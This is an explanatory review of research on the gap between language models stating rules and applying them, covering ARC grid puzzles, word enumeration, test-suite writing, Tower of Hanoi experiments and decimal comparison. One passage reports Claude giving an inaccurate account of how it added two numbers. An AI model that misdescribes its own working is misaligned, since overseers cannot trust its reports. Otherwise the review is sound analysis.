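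The grades may be unreliable because GPT-5.6-Sol judged its own explanations along with QUEEN's, and no chess players checked them. Bias towards its own explanations wouldn't fully explain the grades, though, because GPT-5.6-Sol also gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 for using chess ideas, which was higher than QUEEN's score. The result may not apply to ordinary language models, because much of QUEEN's chess knowledge comes from a separate network whose signals its language model has to put into words.

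## Writing a rule as a program and applying it by hand

When a model writes a rule as a program, researchers can run the program to check its outputs. If another program grades the model's applications of the rule, nobody has to vote on labels the way the psychologists did for the potemkin benchmark.

Rules stated in ordinary words are harder to grade. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, had models solve grid puzzles and state the rules behind them, then classified the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encoded their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. The researchers classified it as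 "correct-unintended", though another grader might have called it wrong.

### Grid puzzles with checkable rules

*PotARCin* uses puzzles from ARC, whose grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use ten colours. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, in which a hidden rule turns an input grid into an output grid, and a test grid to which the solver must apply the same rule. In one puzzle, the inputs are 3×3 grids with one gray cell in each row, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the entire row in the output. Say that left means red, middle means yellow and right means green. Models see colours as numbers (here gray is 5, red 2, yellow 4 and green 3), so a correct definition could be this Python program:

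```
def solve(grid):
    colour = {0: 2, 1: 4, 2: 3}
    return [[colour[row.index(5)]] * 3 for row in grid]
```

The program finds the grey cell in each row, looks up the colour for its position and fills the row with that colour. The researchers ran each model's program on the demonstrations, the test grid, about 250 stored examples and 50 new ones.

A verifier, a program that implements the correct rule, grades the other tasks. In classification, the model sees five pairs of grids and decides whether each follows the rule. For example, a pair breaks the rule if a row with gray on the left turns green. In constrained generation, the model invents a new pair. In inversion, it works backwards from an output to a possible input, so a green row requires gray on the right, a yellow row requires gray in the middle, and a red row requires gray on the left. In editing, it repairs an invalid pair.

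The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 twice each on 400 public puzzles. The models produced the right output for the test grid on 63% to 89% of puzzles and wrote correct programs for 57% to 79%. They passed all five tasks (the definition and the four applications) on only 21% to 58%.

Much of that drop comes from requiring success on all five tasks at once. Given its success rates on the separate tasks, Gemini would pass all five on 40% of puzzles if its failures were independent, but it did so on 58%.

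### Mistakes after a correct program

A better measure of the gap is how often models made mistakes on puzzles for which they had written a correct program. For this comparison, the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed the demonstrations and the test grid. Their published counts for the five models together give these rates:

| Task | Wrong answers, public puzzles | Wrong answers that conflict with the model's own program, public puzzles | Wrong answers, new puzzles |
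|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (each pair) | 7.2% | 6.8% | 18.9% |
| Constrained generation | 16.0% | 10.1% | 39.8% |
| Inversion | 10.1% | 4.9% | 30.5% |

The researchers made the 50 new puzzles by hand. The models had probably seen many of the public puzzles in training. The models also differed a lot in classification, where GPT-5.4 misclassified about 2.8% of the public pairs and MiniMax about 16.6%. A model that always answered "invalid" would be wrong about 29% of the time.

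*PotARCin* emphasises the cases where a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong. In those cases, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time on public puzzles and 17.1% on new ones, compared with 99.1% and 94.0% when both were correct. The researchers take the low figures as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly.

But most of this disagreement is to be expected, because a perfect program would disagree with every wrong classification, even if the model made only one mistake in a thousand. Suppose a model has written the program above and then wrongly accepts a pair in which a row with gray on the left turns green. The program correctly rejects the pair, so it disagrees with the model. The 21.1% therefore doesn't measure how often models misapply their rules, so the error rates are better evidence.

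Some wrong answers agree with the model's own program, partly because a program can pass the demonstrations and the test grid but differ from the verifier on other inputs. In inversion, 65% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and 73% of Gemini's agreed with the model's own program. Those models were probably applying a slightly wrong rule consistently. In constrained generation, a pair can also follow the rule but fail because it is too similar to a demonstration.

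The programs for the new puzzles were much less reliable. Of the 128 that counted as correct in this comparison, only about 67 also passed the stored and newly generated examples. Many of the mistakes on new puzzles may therefore come from a wrong rule rather than from misapplying a correct one.

Each task also began in a fresh conversation, so a model classifying pairs couldn't see the program it had written. It had to work out the rule again and may sometimes have reached a different one. To check whether varied tasks reveal more failures than repeating one task, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. Giving it all five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it one task five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Without constrained generation, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability,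 which repeating any one task would also reveal.

Models are more consistent when they state and apply a rule in the same answer. Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the model's stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct.

A few demonstrations can also fit more than one rule, so a model might reject the official rule for a good reason. This matters most for the invalid pairs that contained people's wrong answers, which models found hardest to reject, accepting 8% to 31% of them on public puzzles and 47% to 71% on new ones. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's wrong attempts at the public puzzles by searching for small changes to a correct program that would reproduce each wrong grid. They found such changes for about half of the attempts,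 but only 1.7% of those attempts matched a program that also fitted every demonstration. Most of the wrong grids they could explain were therefore mistakes rather than answers from another rule that fits, although the search covered only programs close to the correct one.

*PotARCin* has no human baseline for the five tasks. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one team member other than its author solved it, but this check doesn't measure how often people who can state a rule misapply it.

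### Applying a formula that is in view

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) asked ten models to write the solution to a word problem as a formula. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the formula for her income is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. The researchers then gave each model its own formula and a new problem with the same structure, so that it didn't have to work out the rule again. The new problem was about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, uses 142 of them and sells the rest for $17 each.

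Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 matching problems, an error rate of 5%. When the researchers made the numbers larger but kept the formula the same, it solved only 90, an error rate of 53%. The model evidently had the right rule and could use it, so the extra failures probably reflect its arithmetic more than its grasp of the problem.

### Listing the words with a double letter

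*Judging Is Not Enumerating* avoids difficult arithmetic by using rules such as "contains a double letter". Each item has a list of 15 words. Suppose they are letter, candle, river, coffee, planet, bridge, summer, orange, window, tunnel, garden, carpet, yellow, silver and market. Checking them one by one gives five answers: letter, coffee, summer, tunnel and yellow.

The researchers scored lists by F1, which penalises both missing and extra words:

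F1 = 2 × (correct words listed) / (words listed + words that belong on the list)

A model that answers "letter, summer, yellow, bridge" gets three of its four words right and misses two of the five correct words. Its F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or about 0.67 out of a possible 1.

The models handled each rule in three ways. They wrote it as a Python function, which a computer then ran on the list. They judged each word in a separate query. And they listed all the matching words in one answer. These are the F1 scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters:

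| Model | Write the function | Judge single words | List the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 7B | 0.978 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 14B | 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 72B | – | 0.77 | 0.48 |

On average, about five of the 15 words on a list were correct, so a model that copied out the whole list would have scored about 0.5.

The near-perfect functions are less impressive than they look, because the prompt stated the rule in English and the model only had to translate it into Python. The scores also rest on just four very short functions per model, since there were only four rules and the prompt for a function didn't include the word list. Still, they show that the models could state these rules exactly, and that running a function worked far better than applying the rule by hand.

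The models may have trouble with words partly because tokens hide the spelling, so the researchers repeated the test with numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime". The models judged single numbers almost perfectly, with F1 between 0.94 and 1.00, but scored only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing numbers, a gap that difficulty with spelling can't explain.

### Choosing words in order and knowing when to stop

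*Judging Is Not Enumerating* attributes the gap to how models write lists. A model has to choose a first word, then a second given the first, and so on, while deciding after each whether the list is complete. The probability of a list *e₁*, …, *eₖ* is the product of these choices:

*p*(list) = *p*(*e₁*) × *p*(*e₂* | *e₁*) × … × *p*(*eₖ* | *e₁*, …, *eₖ₋₁*) × *p*(stop | *e₁*, …, *eₖ*)

If the model stops after "letter, summer, yellow", it leaves out "coffee" and "tunnel" even if it would have judged both correctly. When it judges one word at a time, it doesn't have to choose the next word or decide when to stop.

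The researchers tested this explanation by having models label all 15 words yes or no in a single answer. The 72B model scored 0.71, almost the same as when it judged words separately (0.72 in this comparison) and far above its 0.48 for listing. For that model, choosing which words to list and when to stop accounts for nearly the entire gap between listing and judging separately. But the 7B model scored only 0.47 when it labelled all the words at once, compared with 0.65 when it judged them separately, so its main difficulty was handling many words in one answer. The 3B model had a more basic problem, since 42% of what it listed wasn't on the original list.

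These results apply to answers that models write without a chain of thought. A model that reasons first can check every word before it starts the list. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's gap on this task almost disappeared.

### Missing answers in answer keys

Developers increasingly use models to write answer keys, and a key that omits a correct answer causes good work to be marked wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* includes data from a system that generates school exercises. An automated evaluator failed 316 fill-in-the-blank exercises for omitting acceptable answers from the key and 33 for including wrong ones. But when the researchers ran the evaluator again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts on such exercises, so the ratio is a rough indication at best.

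The researchers call omission the dominant error, but the word lists don't clearly support that. In one run, the 7B model's lists averaged 5.5 words and the correct lists averaged 4.9, so the model added more wrong words than it left out correct ones.

The researchers have better evidence that omissions are hard to catch. They gave models answer keys of synonyms, some with two wrong words added and others with two correct words removed. The 7B and 14B models caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. Missing words are harder to catch because a reviewer has to think of them first. The 72B model restored 38%, but it also added an average of 5.5 words to keys that were already complete. A few of those may have been valid synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked.

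Incomplete keys can also affect training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 3B model to name numbers that fit a description, such as a prime within a given range. One version earned rewards based on a key written by the 14B model, which included 93% of the correct answers. It reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for a version trained with a complete key. The gap was 18.5 points for synonyms, but that comparison was biased towards the version with the complete key because the same dictionary supplied both its rewards and the final test.

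### Test suites that reject correct programs

Models also write test suites, which check whether a program behaves as it should. The researchers had models write tests from descriptions of 164 programming problems, then ran the tests on 1,560 correct programs and 904 wrong ones. The Qwen2.5 models' suites rejected at least 94% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. The same models judged individual programs fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, but their suites scored only 0.31 to 0.59 on the same measure.

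The rule "contains a double letter" can be written in full as one line of code. A programming problem gives a description and perhaps some examples, with no short rule to turn into a test, so the test's author has to choose inputs and work out the correct output for each. Even a correct solution to compare against wouldn't provide a complete test, because no program can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike.

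Models sometimes invented requirements. In one problem, a function had to separate groups of parentheses, and the description didn't mention badly formed input. The 14B model wrote a test that required an error for such input, so the problem's own reference solution failed the model's test suite. In one run, 115 of this model's 164 suites ran properly but contained a test that the reference solution failed, and another 15 crashed.

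Most of the failures came from wrong expected outputs. When the researchers replaced these with the reference solution's outputs, the share of test suites that the solution passed rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The model had chosen useful inputs but often miscalculated what a correct program should return, which is a failure of execution.

The comparison with judging single programs is somewhat unfair, because one bad test can make a suite reject every correct program. If each of ten tests independently has a 92% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 43% of the time. This may help explain why Michael Konstantinou and colleagues found the reverse for single tests, in work that *Judging Is Not Enumerating* discusses. Models were better at writing single tests than at recognising which ones were correct.

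### Finding the rule before writing it

The double-letter experiment gave models the rule. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, tested whether models could find a rule themselves and then write it as a program. They used four-letter strings, each of which produced a 4×4 grid of dots and stars. In the easiest version, each letter determined one row.

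Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning could both apply a pattern that they often failed to write as a program. When the prompt contained all 16 possible strings and their grids, Qwen-Max's programs got an average of 8.5 grids wrong and DeepSeek-V3.2's got an average of 3.5 wrong. When given only eight of the examples and asked to produce the grid for a new string, both models were right every time.

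When Xu and colleagues described the rule in words, the models they tested turned it into a correct program at least 98% of the time, even for a harder version in which each letter controlled four random cells. Poor coding therefore doesn't explain the bad programs. A small change to the rule could also end the models' success with new strings. When each letter controlled a column instead of a row, Qwen-Max got every new string wrong, and its programs failed on an average of nearly 15 of the 16 grids.

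## Explaining the Tower of Hanoi and solving it

Xu and colleagues found models that could apply a pattern but not write it as a program. Models tend to have the opposite problem with the Tower of Hanoi. They can write a short program that solves the puzzle, but they make mistakes when they follow the same procedure themselves for hundreds of moves.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the left peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the right peg, one disk at a time. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and only onto an empty peg or a larger disk.

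To move *N* disks, the solver moves the top *N* − 1 to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the right peg, and then moves the other *N* − 1 on top of it. Moving *N* − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the solver can apply the rule again and again until only one disk is left to move. With three disks, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3, this takes seven moves. The table lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top:

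| Move | Disk | From | To | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3, 2, 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | Left | Right | 3, 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Left | Middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Right | Middle | 3 | 2, 1 | – |
| 4 | 3 | Left | Right | – | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Middle | Left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | Middle | Right | 1 | – | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | Left | Right | – | – | 3, 2, 1 |

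To move *N* disks, the solver moves the stack of *N* − 1 smaller disks twice and the largest disk once, so if *L*(*N*) is the number of moves, *L*(*N*) = 2*L*(*N* − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, *L*(*N*) = 2^*N* − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. The rule is the same length for any number of disks, so researchers can make the execution longer without making the explanation harder.

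### The algorithm in the prompt

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning-trained models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The models generally began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. Claude solved it with five disks nearly every time but almost never with eight.

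The researchers then added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than discovering one. But accuracy still fell to almost zero at about the same number of disks.

Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so the researchers repeated the test with checker jumping, and the pseudocode didn't help there either. In this puzzle, *n* red checkers and *n* blue ones stand in a row with one empty space between them, and the solver must swap the two colors. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other color, but it can't move backward. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 with four checkers of each color.

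This is a weak answer to the critics because the pseudocode for checker jumping only describes a search, in which the solver tries the possible moves one after another and backs up from dead ends. It does not identify the right move, so it adds little for a model that knows the rules of the puzzle. The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi does determine every move, but it also adds little if the model already knows it. A model that knows the procedure but has trouble executing it would fail at the same point with or without the pseudocode, as these models did.

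### How small errors compound

Independent errors add up over a long puzzle, as in the earlier example of a 100-step procedure. A model that makes each move correctly with probability *p* completes the whole puzzle with probability *p*^(2^*N* − 1):

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97.5% |
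| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model solves the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about once in 29,000 attempts. A wrong answer to a ten-disk puzzle is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the rule. The position of the first mistake, or the error rate per move, would be much more informative.

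By the same arithmetic, a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of solving the puzzle falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, but they also propose that an abrupt drop is a sign of pattern matching and that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. They report sharp drops across nine puzzles, with GPT-5 Pro among the models. For the Tower of Hanoi, at least, a solver that follows the algorithm but makes an error once in a hundred moves would also show a sharp drop.

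A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results of Shojaee and colleagues very well, though. If Claude solved the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time, its accuracy per move would be about 99.8%, and it should solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. It almost never did, and models typically made their first mistake on that puzzle around move 40 or 50. The error rate per move must have been much higher on the longer puzzle.

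Random choice of tokens is not the main cause of these failures. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, so that it always wrote the most probable token, and it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism that could produce a steep drop without any collapse of reasoning. They studied repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi and reversing a list, and found that independent errors fit the data poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies build up in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token counts. The model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. If the error can point in two directions, accuracy on a task of length *c*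 is

*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. Suppose a model gets 99% of 31-move puzzles right and length is proportional to the number of moves. The formula then predicts 24% for 127 moves and 7% for 255, whereas independent errors would give 96% and 92%. Raju and Netrapalli tested their general formula on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely but failed completely on one task.

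### Output limits and requests for code

A few days after the Apple paper appeared, Alex Lawsen published a comment on it, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the text. Lawsen argued that the models were running into limits on the length of their answers. In another person's replication, a model had stopped listing moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grading program would mark that answer as a failure even if every move up to that point was correct.

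Length limits can't explain the main result. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000, enough for twelve disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write. That might explain a list that stops early, but not one with an illegal move near the beginning, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistakes came early.

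*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop after excluding any puzzle whose shortest solution would not fit in a model's answer. Most open models did well with three to five disks and failed with six or more. On puzzles that took 127 moves, reasoning-trained models made their first mistake around move 89 and ordinary models around move 23.

Lawsen may still be right that models take shortcuts on long puzzles. He notes that with many disks they go straight to the final list of moves without working through each position in their chain of thought. Shojaee and colleagues likewise found that models wrote shorter chains of thought once the puzzles became too hard for them, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Such shortcuts could help explain why the error rate per move rises with the number of disks.

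Lawsen also asked models to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did this with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran only a few trials and gives no figures. He concludes that the models' reasoning was intact.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can carry out the steps. Both sides are partly right, because writing the program states the rule, while listing the moves applies it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the program for 15 disks but could not list the moves for eight. This gap between explanation and execution is similar to the one with double letters, where models wrote nearly perfect functions but poor lists.

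The comment was clearly right about another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. They removed those cases from the revised paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks.

### A few moves at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail at the puzzle because the answer is too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro was prompted for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the previous moves had reached. In ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they struggled with as few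 as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

This is good evidence that output limits aren't the only explanation, but it doesn't rule out compounding errors. An eight-disk puzzle takes at least 255 moves however many prompts the researchers spread them over, and a single illegal move could ruin the attempt.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (October 2025) removed the need for models to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 made one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models also had the full history of their moves, and no answer reached the 30,000-token limit. They still failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning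 to earlier positions. With eight disks, about 40% of their moves after such a return were ones they had already tried from that position.

Compounding errors are a less convincing explanation here. Every legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can be undone, so a model can recover from a wrong move. These models seem to have lacked a workable plan for getting from the current position to the goal. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and for the move-by-move test they used the versions of the models without long reasoning.

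Neither team reports giving the models the algorithm. This matters more when a model has to continue from the middle of a puzzle, because the recursive rule starts with a full stack. To apply the rule halfway through, a solver has to work out which part of the procedure the current position belongs to. A model could know the rule for the whole puzzle and still fail to do this.

### A million moves without a mistake

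A different rule makes each step much easier. For an even number of disks, the solver moves the smallest disk every other move, always from left to middle to right and back to left. In between, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The solver needs only the current position and the previous move to work out the next one.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of step to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. They sent GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not reasoning-trained, a separate request for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which an ordinary program passed on to the next request. When the researchers didn't supply a strategy, models most often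 proposed this same one, so earlier failures on the puzzle probably didn't come from not knowing it.

For each move, the program collected answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The model got about one move in a thousand wrong. Without voting, its chance of making a million moves correctly would be practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise this chance to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%.

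The calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent, but they weren't entirely. The model repeatedly gave wrong answers for some positions, and one needed 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution contained no mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the correlation between errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because about 10% of the model's very long answers were wrong.

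Voting was essential for 20 disks but might not have been for eight. At one error per thousand moves, GPT-4.1-mini would solve an eight-disk puzzle without voting about 77% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, had failed at eight disks when it worked a few moves at a time. GPT-4.1-mini would most likely do better because it had a strategy for choosing the next move from the current position, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

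The method works less well for checker jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a strategy that, unlike the Apple pseudocode, identifies a correct move in every position. Most models did better when asked for each move separately than when asked for one long answer. But with twelve checkers of each color, OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the puzzle this way, and voting raised its success rate only to 16%. It was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, and in such cases voting tends to select the wrong move. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, it had been wrong at most 8% of the time on any move, so the right answer could easily win a vote.

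In most of these mistakes, the model chose the right move but made a copying error when writing the new position, such as leaving a checker out of a long row of identical ones. Wrong moves were more common than copying errors in the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but did not test this. Instead, when answers disagreed, they had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and combined the predictions in a vote. This raised o4-mini's success rate with twelve checkers of each color from 16% to 56%.

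### What remains of the original claim

The central measurement in *The Illusion of Thinking* has held up for the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning-trained models from early 2025 could not reliably write out a solution for more than about seven disks, even when the prompt included the algorithm and the output limit was more than long enough.

This finding is much more secure than the conclusion Shojaee and colleagues drew from it, that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning. Some of the same models could write a correct program for 15 disks, and a weaker model could make more than a million correct moves when a program kept track of the position and checked its answers by voting. The failures are better evidence that models lose track during a long procedure than that they don't understand the rule. Su and colleagues have the best evidence of a deeper problem, since their models kept returning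 to the same positions even when they didn't have to remember the current one, but those models had to find a strategy for themselves.

Shojaee and colleagues report no scores for people, so it is also unclear how unusual these failures are. Many people who can explain the recursive rule would surely make a mistake when writing out 255 moves.

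## Explaining arithmetic and carrying it out

Models can misapply a rule even when it takes only one step, rather than the hundreds in the Tower of Hanoi. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that two chatbots wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4's explanation was that "90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", which supports the opposite answer. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. GPT-4o brought up software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

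Both models could explain how to compare decimals: line up the decimal points, then compare the digits from left to right. Claude used the same two numbers as its example and compared them correctly.

### Zhang's three claims

Zhang calls this pattern "computational split-brain syndrome", by analogy with patients who can describe actions they can't perform. The account covers models that answer without using tools or writing out their reasoning.

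Zhang first claims that number symbols have mixed meanings. A model stores each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding, and training has to find one embedding that suits every context where the token appears. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Its embeddings were also out of numerical order, with "10" closer to "1" than to "9".

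The embeddings are weak evidence. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so "10" shares a token with "1", and "9.11" has no embedding of its own. Zhang also describes "6" as closer to "10" than to "7", but gives distances of 0.59 to "10" and 0.40 to "7", which is the reverse. The continuations are more convincing, since they show that the model associates the whole string "9.11" with the September 11 attacks.

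Zhang's second claim is that the network can only approximate operations. To answer 43 × 78, attention gathers the two numbers and the multiplication sign, and then the feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer, has to produce 3,354. Zhang proves that a common type of feed-forward network can't multiply exactly over an unlimited range, because its output is made of straight pieces and the function *xy* is curved. Zhang infers that training fills the network with memorized results instead. In Llama 2 7B, the internal state during a calculation gradually became more similar to its final form across the layers. The similarity rose from about 0.07 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Zhang takes this as a sign of pattern fitting.

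The proof doesn't apply to the 9.11 error, because comparing two numbers only requires checking whether *x* − *y* is positive, and subtraction is linear. The proof also doesn't rule out multiplying digit by digit, as people do on paper, which requires only single-digit products and addition. The gradual change across layers is consistent with either explanation, since a network that followed an exact method in stages could show it too.

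Zhang's third claim is that training doesn't connect instructions to execution. A model learns to predict the next token in both explanations of multiplication and calculations, but Zhang argues that nothing makes it use the explanations to do the calculations. To look for a separation between the two, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction, an equation such as 56 × 76 = 4256, and a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Llama 2 7B's internal representations of the instructions clustered far from those of the other two forms.

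Zhang displays the clusters with t-SNE, a method that reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances. Zhang also calculated the distances between cluster averages without the projection, and they show the same separation. The separation is hard to interpret, though, because instructions and equations differ in length, vocabulary and style. A model could easily represent them differently and still use one to work out the other. The equations also included their answers, so the model didn't have to do any calculations.

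Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides better evidence for the third claim. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the total while another dealt with the final digits, according to TechSpot. But when someone asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, according to the blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025). Claude had correctly explained the method that schools teach, but it had used a different one.

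### Where the 9.11 error comes from

A simpler explanation of the error is tokenization. Ni (2026) points out in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that a tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 above 9.9 because 11 is greater than 9.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, examined a similar error in Llama 3.1 8B. Asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the model was wrong when the prompt marked the question with "Q:" and the answer with "A:", but right when the format was plainer. Sandoval ran each version 1,000 times, but with the randomness switched off, so the repeats add almost nothing. In a more informative test, Sandoval copied the output of attention at one layer from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected the answer. Copying it the other way caused the error.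 The network could therefore make the comparison, but whether it did depended on the format of the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that its architecture makes reliable comparison impossible.

Sandoval's other examples also cast doubt on the token explanation. In the format that produced the error, the model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 and 3.4 with 3.25, although 12 is greater than 7 and 25 is greater than 4. It failed on 10.9 and 10.11, which are also version numbers of Apple's Mac operating system. Mixed meanings may therefore be part of the cause after all, but Sandoval tried only five pairs.

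Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested more directly whether models represent the size of a number. They prompted seven small open models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models chose correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the larger number from each model's internal state, and it was right at least 93% of the time. For Llama 2 7B, which belongs to the model family that Zhang examined, the classifier was right 98% of the time and the model's own answers 51%. The models' internal states therefore still contained information about the numbers' sizes, even if the symbols also carried other meanings.

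This comparison favors the classifier, which was trained on the task, while the models saw a single example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on it too, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Ordinary training could therefore remove most of the gap between what the models represented and what they answered. The models also made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation, and the larger GPT-4.1 got 94% of the mixed pairs right without extra training.

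### What written steps make possible

These models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The number of layers limits how many operations a model can do in sequence before it writes a token. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a test of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, in which each extra operation in a chain cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. A chain of thought lets the model do more operations in sequence, because each new token gives it another pass through all its layers.

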